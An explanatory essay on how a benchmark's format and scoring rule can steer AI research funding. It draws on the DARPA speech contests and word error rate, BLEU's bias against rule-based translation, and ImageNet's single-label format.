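# How a Benchmark's Format Steers Which AI Research Gets Funded

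## What a benchmark's format is and how it could steer funding

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare methods. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) add in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that a research community has to adopt the set as its shared basis for comparison. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) count four components: a prediction target, a split dataset, a metric and a public leaderboard. They trace the practice to the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA needed to know whether the projects it funded were making progress.

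Whoever builds a benchmark chooses a format as well as a set of problems. The format has four parts: how the problem is encoded (English, a formal language, pixels), how the answer is encoded (a letter, a number, a page of text), the grader that turns an answer into a score, and the interaction and resources allowed. The resources are easy to overlook. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives each AI system one attempt at each of 68 open mathematical conjectures, with no network connection and a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. Under those limits, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures. With repeated attempts and larger budgets, it resolved five.

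A benchmark's format steers research if it changes which methods receive effort or money, and if that effort or money would have gone elsewhere had the same problems been posed in another format. The second condition is harder to establish.

### One inequality in five formats

Take a statement from school algebra: if a and b are real numbers and a² + b² = 2, then ab is at most 1. The proof takes a line or two. A square is never negative, so (a − b)² ≥ 0. Multiplying out gives a² + b² ≥ 2ab, the left side equals 2, and so ab ≤ 1. Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *miniF2F*, print this inequality as an example from their set of 488 formal mathematics problems. A benchmark designer could pose it in at least five ways:

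| Version | What the solver receives | What the solver returns | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | "If a² + b² = 2, then ab 1", with six options: ≤, ≥, =, <, >, none of these | A letter | String match |
| Numerical question | "Find the smallest C such that ab ≤ C whenever a² + b² = 2" | A number | Check that two numbers are equal |
| Written proof | "Prove that ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2" | An argument in prose | Human referee or language model |
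| Formal statement | `(a b : ℝ) (h₀ : a^2 + b^2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1` | A proof in the same formal language | Proof checker |
| Environment | The current goal, and a set of permitted proof steps | The next step, repeatedly | Proof checker, run after each step |

The systems given these tests are built in different ways. In supervised learning, engineers fit a model to examples labeled with the right answers, then test it on examples they held back. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of mostly human writing, which Toner describes in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* as a kind of imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, receives a reward when one succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat what led to the reward. Plenty of mathematical software calculates or searches without learning anything.

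Nearly all of these can enter the multiple-choice version, which needs only a supervised classifier with six outputs or a short script. Grading an answer costs almost nothing, and a blind guess is right one time in six. A script can improve on that without any algebra or proof. Setting a = b = 1 gives a product of 1, which eliminates < and >; setting a = √2 and b = 0 gives 0, which eliminates = and ≥ and leaves two options. Models can also learn to exploit the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model on the answer options alone. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with ten options per question, it scored 41%, against 10% for chance. They also found that models write longer responses when they see options, so a full multiple-choice run cost about as much as generating free-form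 answers and checking them with a second model, and sometimes more.

The numerical question has no answer options. A numerical optimiser can still solve it by moving around the circle a² + b² = 2 and recording the largest product it finds. The grader has to do more than match strings, since 1/√2 and √2/2 are the same number. A guess has no fixed chance of success, but the chance may be good, because anyone who tries only a = b = 1 gets full marks. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) recast olympiad-level "prove this" problems as six-option and best-constant questions, then graded the reasoning as well as the final answer. Among 29 language models available in the first half of 2025, accuracy fell by as much as 65.5 percentage points once the steps had to be sound. One of the flaws they screened for was drawing a general conclusion from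 a convenient special case, as a guess based on a = b = 1 does.

A benchmark that requires written proofs excludes optimisers and classifiers, leaving only systems that can write an argument. Grading becomes the main expense. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, thirty referees handled 39 submissions, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the organisers must repeat the effort for every new system. Language models can replace the referees. Sheng and colleagues built judges that agreed well with human markers on average, though the one that looked for arithmetic slips was right only 71% of the time. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can spot inconsistencies in scientific papers, reports that model judges favoured answers from their own model families, and it kept to multiple choice partly for this reason. Written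 proofs give no credit for a bare guess, but a fluent wrong argument might earn some, since Chandak and colleagues found that when strong models judged answers without a reference solution, over 80% of their mistakes were accepting wrong answers.

The formal statement in the table is written in the language of Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks formal proofs). One valid proof is a single line that calls an automatic routine for nonlinear inequalities and gives it the facts that a², b² and (a − b)² are not negative. The last of these is the whole idea of the school proof. A method must produce Lean, so a system that finds the argument but cannot formalise it scores zero. A lucky guess also scores zero, because the checker rejects anything short of a proof. The human work shifts from marking answers to preparing problems. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a trained person needs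 fifteen minutes to formalise a statement and a second person needs about half that to review it.

Formalising can also change the problem. "Find the smallest C" has no direct equivalent as a theorem, so the formaliser usually writes the answer into the statement and asks for a proof that it is correct. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this is sometimes much easier than solving the original problem.

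In the environment version, a program applies one proof step, receives what remains to be shown, and applies another. This suits both reinforcement learning and plain search. Zheng, Han and Polu ran a simple searcher that keeps a queue of unfinished proofs, takes the first one, tries every step on a fixed list, and returns to the queue whatever did not raise an error. It uses no English and learns nothing. Grading takes computing time at each step, but no human time. The searcher proved up to 44 of the 244 test statements, though not our inequality, which needs facts that the list could not supply. All 44 are real proofs, so it would be odd to compare them to lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test.

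### Four channels from format to money

A benchmark's format can steer funding most directly by excluding some methods and problems. A method that cannot produce an answer in the required format has no score for its advocates to cite in a grant application. Some benchmarks of unsolved mathematics accept only objects that a computer can check, such as a graph or a polynomial. Adamczewski and Bloom object that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement and cannot take that form. Their own formal format covers more problems but still excludes conjectures that nobody can yet state with the definitions in Lean's mathematical library.

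A team can usually add whatever a benchmark's format requires, so what excludes it is often the cost. For example, a group with a good optimiser could hire people to build the component that writes the proof. Teams may also have to pay for data and computing power. A single run of *FrontierMath Erdős* costs roughly $20,000. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about a hundred critical studies, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach a high score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. It also reports the argument that benchmarks which need a lot of data favour companies over universities. If that is right, a costly format affects who gets funded even when it is neutral between methods.

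A benchmark's format can steer funding in a third way when developers reuse its grader to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic grader supplies the rewards. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to build a training environment, and proposes that tasks become easier to train for as they become easier to verify. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes much the same argument in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), where the conditions are that a system can start afresh, make many attempts efficiently and receive a reward. These are practitioners' rules of thumb, and neither man offers a measurement, but the five versions of the inequality show why the rule is plausible. The Lean checker can reward millions of attempts and never rewards a false proof. The multiple-choice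 grader is just as fast, but it rewards one blind guess in six, and training then reinforces whatever produced the guess. Referees are far too slow to grade so many attempts. A company deciding where to put its computing power therefore has a reason to prefer the formal version, whether or not formal proofs are what mathematicians want.

The last channel is legibility. An official or investor who knows no algebra can compare "44 out of 244" with last year's figure, but cannot do the same with a referee's request for minor revisions. The textbook chapter *Datasets* quotes the computational linguist Kenneth Church as saying that funding for DARPA's speech programme continued "because funders could measure progress over time." But a legible number can also mislead funders. On six-option questions, a system that knows 76% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 80% on average. On two-option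 questions, it needs to know only 60% to get the same score. Guessing does not inflate scores this way on the formal version, and a reader can't tell from the percentage alone which kind of test produced it.

How much each channel matters depends on the kind of funding. With grants, officials choose whom to support, and they may commission the benchmark themselves. The US standards institute NIST, for example, invested over $6.5 million in the FERET face-recognition challenge between 1993 and 1998. Raji and colleagues write that the aim was to draw researchers towards a technology that the Department of Defense wanted. With a prize, the scoring rule largely determines who gets paid, as when Netflix paid $1 million in 2009 to the winners of a contest to predict film ratings. Benchmarks influence venture capital less directly, through scores in marketing material, which Eriksson and colleagues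 describe as a means of attracting investors and customers. Legibility probably matters most there. Companies also fund their own research by assigning staff and computing power to it, and here the training signal is likely to matter more than what an outsider can read. This kind of funding is also the hardest to observe, because a company can move people between projects without telling anyone why.

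Funding tied to a benchmark can in turn shape the methods researchers develop. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026), on models of atoms and molecules, warns that once a benchmark becomes a target for funding, developers drift towards designs that score well on it, sometimes sacrificing performance on the cases that matter in practice.

### What would count as evidence of steering

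The best evidence comes from running the same methods on the same problems in two formats. Zheng, Han and Polu did this with one theorem-proving model in two formal languages, using comparable computing power for training and equal computing power at test time. Chandak and colleagues did it with multiple choice and free answers, and the ranking of models changed. Several proprietary chat models rose, while some models with downloadable weights fell. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of understanding long recordings, the model answered correctly only in multiple choice for 19% of question-model pairs, and only in open-answer form for 6%. Since the questions hardly differ between formats, the format is the natural explanation.

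Such comparisons have two weaknesses. First, translating a problem into another format can change it. A formal statement can give away the answer, for example, and Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions because the questions made no sense, or had no single answer, without the options. Second, and more important for funding, a reordered leaderboard shows that the format can change who wins, but showing that this changed anyone's funding requires a record of funders acting on the ranking.

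A funder's stated reasons come next because they supply the link to money. They might appear in a call for proposals, a prize rule or a programme manager's recollections. They are weaker evidence because people give reasons with an audience in mind, often years later, and because the reasons tend to concern having a score at all. Church's remark, for example, explains why regular measurement kept a programme alive, but not whether a different scoring rule would have sent the money to different methods. It is also a researcher's explanation, not the agency's.

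Timing alone is the weakest evidence that a benchmark steered funding. When a method takes off and attracts investment after a benchmark appears, the faster computers and more plentiful data of the same years could explain the growth. The causation may also run backwards, since an agency that already intends to spend on face recognition has good reason to commission a face-recognition benchmark first. And people are more likely to remember a benchmark if a boom followed it.

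The Netflix contest shows how far dates can mislead. Researchers had proposed matrix factorisation, which fills in a table of ratings from a small number of hidden factors, for films by 1998, eight years before the contest opened, and for search engines by 1990. Many people still credit the contest with the discovery that the technique works well for recommendations. According to *Datasets*, the contest added a clear leaderboard and credible data, which helped to establish that the method beat its rivals. That may well be a kind of steering, but the dates cannot separate the effect of the scoring rule from that of the million-dollar prize or the 100 million ratings that Netflix released.

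## Speech and translation: scoring rules chosen by a funder

About twenty years before the Netflix contest, DARPA began to tie its funding for speech recognition to scored tests. Government agencies had earlier paid for language research for years without an agreed way to tell whether it was working, but that arrangement had collapsed by then.

### ALPAC, Pierce and the funding drought

By 1964 the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had supported the automatic processing of foreign languages, mainly machine translation, for about a decade. At their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce, an executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) recognises two justifications for funding such research. Either the field is intellectually challenging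 and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or the work clearly promises early savings, better performance or an answer to an operational need. The committee thought that most projects relied on the second justification, and by that standard they did poorly. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators registered and no requests for a full-time one. No machine had translated general scientific text, and the committee saw no immediate prospect of it. Hutchins (1996) thought that an appendix by committee member John Carroll, who ran an experiment in grading translations, had as much impact as the report itself.

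The Academy's reviewers feared that the report would also end support for computational linguistics, which uses computers to study language. Pierce therefore recommended $2.5 to $3 million a year for that field, enough for four or five centres, excluding practical applications. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, found only a few American institutions still working on machine translation after the report, among them the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA. Pangeanic, a translation company, however, considers the report's impact exaggerated because some projects continued, notably at Wayne State University.

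In 1969 Pierce attacked speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), a retrospective named after the letter, summarises his argument. People hear little of what others say and fill in the rest from memory, which is why a native speaker on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't. A general speech recogniser would therefore need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Pierce also accused researchers of spending a great deal of money without learning anything clear or certain, and compared the appeal of their work to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline." Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research for several years.

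*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research based on interviews, archives and publication counts, describes wider damage from the letter. It reports that Pierce's criticism largely ended interest in funding computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986. The main exception was a DARPA project on speech understanding in the early 1970s. According to KubeDojo's online history, *The DARPA SUR Program*, the project's goal was a system that by 1976 could handle a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, spoken by cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with less than 10% "semantic error". A semantic error was an interpretation that would cause the wrong action. Misheard words that made no difference to the task didn't count, so the rule should suit systems that use grammar and context to fill gaps. DARPA had set a numerical target for speech well before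 the 1980s, but with a different scoring rule.

### Shared data and hidden tests

In AI more broadly, DARPA had mostly backed people it trusted. Koch and Peterson describe a $2.2 million grant to MIT in 1963, followed by three decades of annual grants of $2 million to $3 million to leading researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT. Some programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the work, so they watched the other grantees during presentations and judged progress from "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness."

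In 1985, by the same account, the programme manager Allen Sears had only a small budget for speech and proposed a competition for it. Teams would run their systems on recordings they had never seen. The most accurate would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987. *Datasets* credits Wayne with the idea as well. The arrangement became known as the common task framework. DARPA defined the task, all teams received the same data, and the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, ran the tests. One early product was TIMIT, a collection of recordings of 630 speakers reading ten sentences each, divided into training and test portions.

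Some parts of DARPA's approach were older. In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) trace the history of benchmarking as competition back to two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, who asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits. In 1963 Highleyman offered to mail the resulting 1,800 characters to any laboratory for the cost of copying and shipping. One recognition method had scored 78.4% in its inventors' own tests but scored only 19.6% on the shared characters. Highleyman called the dataset temporary and incomplete, but laboratories used it as a standard. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that DARPA added the authority and the money to make a whole field work this way.

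Orr and Kang quote early objections to the evaluations. Sceptics in other agencies replied that no amount of measuring would turn water into gasoline, and researchers felt they were back in first grade. But some laboratories later joined the evaluations without any DARPA funding, and researchers who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour.

The people closest to the programme are frank about its purpose. An abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) says the common tasks began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud." *Emerging trends* (Church, 2017), a tribute to Wayne, argues that no other sort of programme could have been funded at the time, at least in America. This is good evidence that a readable score brought money back to the field. Whether it also favoured particular methods depends on how the scoring worked.

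### Word error rate

Speech researchers score a transcript by its word error rate. A program lines up the recogniser's output with a correct transcript, the reference, in whichever way needs the fewest corrections. It then counts the words that the recogniser replaced (substitutions), left out (deletions) or added (insertions):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

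Take a sentence from TIMIT, "Jane may earn more money by working hard", and suppose that a recogniser returns "Jean may earn her more money working hard":

| | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Jane | may | earn | – | more | money | by | working | hard |
| Output | Jean | may | earn | her | more | money | – | working | hard |
| Error | substitution | | | insertion | | | deletion | | |

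Three errors against eight reference words give an error rate of 37.5%, though a listener would still understand the meaning. The output "Jane may earn no money by working hard" would have an error rate of only 12.5%, even though it means the opposite of the reference sentence.

Any system that outputs words can enter a test like this, but the format still affected which kinds of work succeeded. DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop for the programme's contractors, describes Carnegie Mellon's recogniser, which labelled stretches of sound as phonetic units and then looked for words whose pronunciations matched the labels. More than 150 rules generated alternative pronunciations, such as "Columbia" with three syllables instead of four. The designers also set limits based on their own observations. For example, they expected an "s" to last between 50 and 250 milliseconds,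 and the system penalised any interpretation outside that range.

The research company BBN used a hidden Markov model instead. The model treats speech as a chain of hidden states, roughly pieces of sounds, each with its own probabilities of producing different acoustic measurements. Training adjusts these probabilities to fit transcribed recordings. Given a new recording, the system searches for the word sequence most likely to have produced it.

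BBN's method needed transcribed speech to learn from and a test on more speech of the same kind, and the common task framework supplied both. If the error rate was too high, BBN's engineers could add data and re-estimate all the probabilities together, whereas Carnegie Mellon's team had to work out which rule was missing. A rule that explained an unusual pronunciation perfectly might correct very few words. Word error rate counts only wrong words, and it counts every "the" as heavily as a rare place name, so being roughly right about common patterns improves the score more than being exactly right about rare ones. The two methods differed in degree, since Carnegie Mellon's system also weighted its phonetic labels by probability.

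Koch and Peterson report that in 1987 BBN's statistical model narrowly beat Carnegie Mellon's rule-based system, to general surprise. The next year five more teams took part, and BBN's model won decisively. John Makhoul, who helped build it, told Koch and Peterson that theory-minded linguists had previously dismissed such models as "dumb engineering." In its final report to DARPA, BBN claimed the highest accuracy to date on the government's standard 1,000-word test.

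Hidden Markov models, the winning method, predate the contest, which weakens the appearance of steering. Picone's *Continuous Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models* dates their introduction to speech processing to the mid-1970s. The workshop proceedings show that DARPA's programme already included them at BBN and at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in March 1987, when the contractors met to review the past year's work. The contest probably settled an argument within the programme, and it may have moved money afterwards. Carnegie Mellon's system might also have lost if DARPA had scored by semantic error, as it did in the 1970s. Scoring the same two systems that way would help show how much the result depended on counting words.

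### BLEU and the rule-based translator

For translation, researchers did compare two graders on the same systems. Word error rate suits translation badly because a sentence has many good translations, with different words in different orders. BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, allows for some of this variety by comparing a machine's output with several human translations. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) explains the calculation with a machine-translated sentence about a prisoner. The sentence begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and ends with "which will to Miami, Florida," and four human translations serve as references.

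The first step is n-gram precision. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and its precision is the share of such runs in the output that also appear in a reference. BLEU caps the credit for repetition, so a system can't score well by writing "the the the". Punctuation marks count as words:

| Length of run | Runs in the output | Runs also in a reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 18 | 15 | 0.83 |
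| 2 words | 17 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 3 words | 16 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 4 words | 15 | 3 | 0.20 |

Next, BLEU combines the four precisions into a geometric mean: multiply them together and take the fourth root, which gives 0.42.

The last step is a brevity penalty. Without it, a system could score well by returning only a few words it was likely to get right. If the output has c words and the reference closest to it in length has r words, and c is less than r, BLEU multiplies the score by e^(1 − r/c). Here both lengths are 18, so the score stays at 0.42. If the output had only 12 words, the factor would be about 0.61. In a real evaluation, BLEU totals the counts and lengths over the whole test set.

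BLEU checks only short runs of words, so a bad translation can easily get a good score. Callison-Burch and colleagues cut the example translation wherever a two-word run has no match in the references, then shuffle the pieces. At least 40,320 orderings receive a similar score, and most of them are gibberish. The words "when" and "taken" match nothing in the references, so replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" would not lower the score.

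NIST ran yearly translation tests for a DARPA programme, scoring systems with both BLEU and human judges, who rated fluency and adequacy (how much of the meaning survived) from 1 to 5. In 2005, the Arabic-to-English entry that the judges ranked first came sixth of seven on BLEU. One of its sentences said that Iran's foreign minister "will not attend" a conference, where a reference translation described him as boycotting it. The judges gave the sentence 4s and 5s, but BLEU gives no credit for a paraphrase that none of the references uses.

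That entry was partly human work, because English speakers had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. The other six were statistical systems trained on the same collection of translated text, and most were tuned to raise BLEU. Among those six, BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in the judges' adequacy scores (an R² of 0.87). Adding the seventh entry cut R² to 0.14 for adequacy, and from 0.742 to 0.002 for fluency. With only seven data points, one outlier can lower R² that much.

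Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with Systran, a fully automatic, rule-based translator. They compared it with two statistical systems on French-to-English text from the European Parliament. The first had trained on the full collection, 14 to 15 million words in each language. They weakened the second by training it on one sixty-fourth of the data, which left its BLEU score slightly above Systran's. They computed the BLEU scores on 2,000 sentences, and three judges rated 300 sentences from each system. Systran came last on BLEU, but the judges' ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated its quality.

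Only the grader changes here, so the experiment is good evidence that BLEU was biased against one kind of method. The statistical systems probably matched the references' wording more often because they built their output from phrases in the same parliamentary record the test came from, while Systran worded its translations differently. Callison-Burch and colleagues conclude that BLEU is suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing similar ones, but not for comparing radically different approaches, which is the comparison a funder needs when deciding which approach to support.

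It is unclear whether the bias cost anyone money, since the paper doesn't trace a lost grant. The paper mentions attempts to add grammar or distinguish between word senses that had failed to raise BLEU, and suggests reassessing them with human judges. If researchers dropped such work because of the score, BLEU steered their effort. Rule-based systems could still compete. Koehn (2006) lists one, Systran, among the entrants to a shared translation task, alongside Microsoft and several universities.

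### The monoculture claim

Koch and Peterson trace a broader change in AI research to these tests. In their account, benchmarking replaced the many qualities that scientists value in a theory with one, predictive accuracy. Once researchers needed a record score to publish in the best venues, their safest choice was to make a small improvement to the leading method. Neural networks then improved reliably with more data and computing power. Companies with plenty of both took over the research agenda, and the field became a "monoculture" of ever larger networks.

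They support this with 45 interviews and a keyword search for five approaches across 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues. Publications on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) rose sharply in 2013, the year after a network won the ImageNet contest in image recognition. Output on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of a fast-growing field shrank. Eriksson and colleagues overstate this when they write that the other methods "rapidly faded away".

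The evidence is thinner for speech. The papers date from 1993 to 2018, so the counts begin six years after DARPA's first contest and can't show the move from rules to statistics. For that shift, Koch and Peterson rely on archives and on the memories of people, several of whom ran the tests or built the winning systems. Their own history also includes about 25 years in which benchmarks coexisted with a variety of methods, as decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models each had a period of popularity. They attribute this variety to the limited computers of the time and to reviewers and theorists who still cared about efficiency and simplicity. If they are right, benchmarking alone did not produce the monoculture. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the study, gives an account that seems closer to the evidence. It describes a symbiosis between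 benchmarking and deep learning, in which benchmarks rewarded what deep learning did best and deep learning's opacity made other kinds of evaluation harder.

The turn to statistics has other explanations too. In *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Liberman (2021) describe a field that has shifted between rationalism and empiricism more than once, and they see signs of another shift. In an article summarised by AAAI (the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence), Wayne and the linguist Mark Liberman credit strong multiyear funding, larger datasets and faster computers as well as the common tasks.

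The statistical systems also worked outside the tests. Orr and Kang use the Netflix prize to show that a method can win a contest and be of no practical use. The winning entry combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix never put it into service because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering. Speech recognition, by contrast, did find practical uses, and Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* lists dictation and telephone services among its commercial ones. Liberman (2015), in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, asked a phone for the French word for "dog", and it transcribed the question correctly and answered "chien". A 2015 product is distant evidence about a 1987 contest, but it makes it hard to argue that scoring by word error rate directed funding to methods with no practical use.

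If Church is right, the programme would not have existed without scoring, so the contests did not take a healthy budget away from the linguists. Carnegie Mellon's rule-based team would not have had its place in 1987 without the scored testing in which it later lost. Word error rate may have steered how the budget was spent, but scored testing had helped to create that budget. Even with scored testing, DARPA's funding for speech research declined in the late 1990s, according to Speech Technology.

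## Image recognition: one label per picture

The best-known contest in image recognition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, ran every year from 2010 to 2017. It came from university researchers, and the money easiest to connect with it came from companies. In speech and translation, the agency that paid for the research also organised the tests.

### A photograph in, a name out

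The contest drew on ImageNet, a database of about 14 million photographs from the web, filed under nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the main task, classification, in which a program receives a photograph and picks from a fixed list of 1,000 categories, none of which contains another. From 2012 the organisers supplied 1,281,167 labelled photographs for training, at least 732 per category, and kept the labels of 100,000 test photographs secret.

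Each photograph has one correct label, however many things it shows. A picture with the label "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program has no way to know which fruit the organisers meant. They therefore allowed five guesses:

top-5 error = (test pictures where none of the five guesses matches the label) / (all test pictures)

The organisers settled for one label per picture to limit the work. They estimated that checking 60,000 pictures for each of 200 kinds of object, one question at a time, would take 80 times the work of giving 150,000 pictures one label each. Instead, they ran a web search for a category such as "whippet" and paid online workers to pick out the results that contained one. About 49,000 people did this work, according to *Datasets*.

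With one label per picture, a program gets no credit for naming a second object, locating it, or describing how two objects relate. The contest uses still photographs, so it doesn't test video or the recognition of actions that take more than one frame to identify. It also doesn't test learning from few examples, whereas entrants to an older benchmark, Caltech 101, commonly had 15 to 30 training pictures per category. The contest's main predecessor, PASCAL VOC, included tasks for locating objects, outlining them and recognising actions, but it had only 20 categories and, in 2010, fewer than 20,000 pictures.

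Any supervised classifier with 1,000 outputs can enter ImageNet. The benchmark favors methods that keep improving with more examples, because the score doesn't adjust for how much data or computing power a program used.

### AlexNet and the auction

In 2012 the second-placed team used Fisher vectors, which summarise many small, hand-designed measurements of a picture in one long list of numbers. A simple classifier then sorted the lists into categories. The winner, AlexNet, was a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto. It learned its own features from the raw colour values, with 60 million adjustable parameters trained on graphics processors. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's.

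By 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rates as 28.2% in 2010, 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification task. Russakovsky and colleagues note that methods based on Fisher vectors performed strongly every year through 2014, but the networks improved faster.

Companies were quick to put money into neural networks after the contest. In an extract from his book *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz writes that Baidu offered Hinton $12 million, but Hinton instead formed a company with two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, and auctioned it by email from a hotel room near Lake Tahoe. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid in the auction, which took place around a conference in December 2012, little more than two months after the contest. Google announced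 the purchase in March 2013. Levine, in *Google Buys Neural Net Startup, Boosting Its Speech Recognition, Computer Vision Chops*, notes that Google disclosed no price and had recently given Hinton's group a $600,000 grant. BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*, which draws on Metz's book, puts the price at $44 million, for a company with three employees and no product. In December 2013 Facebook hired another neural network veteran, Yann LeCun, to head its research centre, and the blog Marginally Interesting (2014) lists a new Amazon laboratory as part of the same wave of recruitment.

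Observers disagreed about what Google had paid for. Engadget's *Google acquires neural network startup that may help it hone speech recognition* (2013) connected the purchase with the group's work on object recognition. In remarks to *Wired*, reprinted by UW CSE (2013), the computer scientist Ed Lazowska credited Hinton's work with revolutionising language understanding and translation. Hinton told AFP (2013) that he wanted to see "what we can do with very large-scale computation." Given the timing, the contest probably triggered the auction, but none of these statements shows whether the bidders cared how the contest posed its problems or simply wanted the three people who had won it by ten points.

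### Values in the test

Dotan and Milli (2020) point out in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had already won four computer vision contests with neural networks between May 2011 and September 2012, but with much less effect than the ImageNet win. Dotan and Milli argue that ImageNet's scale made the difference, and that treating a win at that scale as decisive is a choice.

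The number of training pictures per category can determine which method wins a contest, since one method may be more accurate with 20 and another with 1,000. Citing ImageNet as proof that deep learning is simply better assumes that the right test provides abundant data and computing power. Researchers did not always accept that assumption. Jia Deng, lead author on the 2009 paper that introduced the database, recalled sceptics asking why anyone would try to recognise thousands of objects before they could recognise one well.

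Dotan and Milli also argue that this choice carries social values. The need for expensive processors and large datasets favours rich companies and makes everyone else depend on them, and collecting data about people reduces their privacy. Training also uses energy, and they cite an estimate that one large language model caused more than three times the lifetime carbon emissions of a car. Researchers who rank methods by accuracy alone implicitly accept these effects, usually without discussing them.

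An experiment would strengthen the first half of Dotan and Milli's argument. They illustrate the crossing curves with a toy graph, but someone could train AlexNet and the Fisher-vector system on progressively smaller parts of ImageNet to see whether their order reverses. The point about concentrated power fits later years better than 2012, when the winners were a professor and two graduate students. Dotan and Milli also cite OpenAI's finding that the computing power behind record results doubled about every two years before 2012 and every three to four months afterwards. Cheaper and faster graphics processors could account for part of that change, whatever the contest rewarded. Still, top-5 error gave entrants no reason to save data or electricity, whereas a score that penalised their use would have.

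### What a single label hides

In 2020, two groups re-examined ImageNet's pictures to find out what the labels had missed. One of them, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, had people check 10,000 pictures for *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020). The annotators found objects from at least two of the 1,000 categories in 2,156 pictures, more than a fifth. For 650 of those, most annotators thought the main object was something other than what the official label named. Models scored over ten points lower on pictures with several objects, but the gap almost vanished when naming any of the objects counted as correct.

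Models often predicted the official label even where people would have chosen another. For example, a person may well label a picture of a "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, as "military uniform", because the uniform takes up more of the picture. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that models learn that uniforms often appear in pickelhaube pictures, while the helmets rarely appear in uniform pictures, so they answer "pickelhaube" when both appear. This raises their scores without making them better at recognizing what is in the photograph.

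Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled all 50,000 pictures in the public validation set. They kept the original label where a group of models all agreed with it, which left 24,889 pictures for people to check. About 29% of the re-annotated pictures showed several objects or fitted several synonymous categories, such as ImageNet's separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

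The researchers then estimated how far models had learned the labellers' habits. A photograph of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor and a keyboard, which have their own categories. A program that recognised everything and picked one correct name at random would match the official label "desktop computer" only 29.9% of the time. Two of the best models matched it 71.1% of the time. The line relating accuracy on the old labels to accuracy on the new ones had a slope of 0.86 for the less accurate half of the models and 0.51 for the more accurate half, so later gains carried over much less to the new labels. This is good evidence that the one-label format steered effort within deep learning, since part of what looked like progress was skill at predicting which correct name the labellers had chosen.

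A newer relabelling also raised the scores of some kinds of model more than others. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, judge about 12% of the original labels wrong. They find several valid labels for 33.3% of the pictures and none for 3.8%. The share with several labels is higher than in earlier studies, partly because the new annotators at first tried to record everything visible. With the new labels, the accuracy of multimodal models, which take both pictures and text as input, rose by five to six points, while that of classifiers trained on ImageNet rose by at most 1.2 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 went from 72.5% to 77.6%, and EVA-02, the strongest of the trained classifiers, stayed at about 91%.

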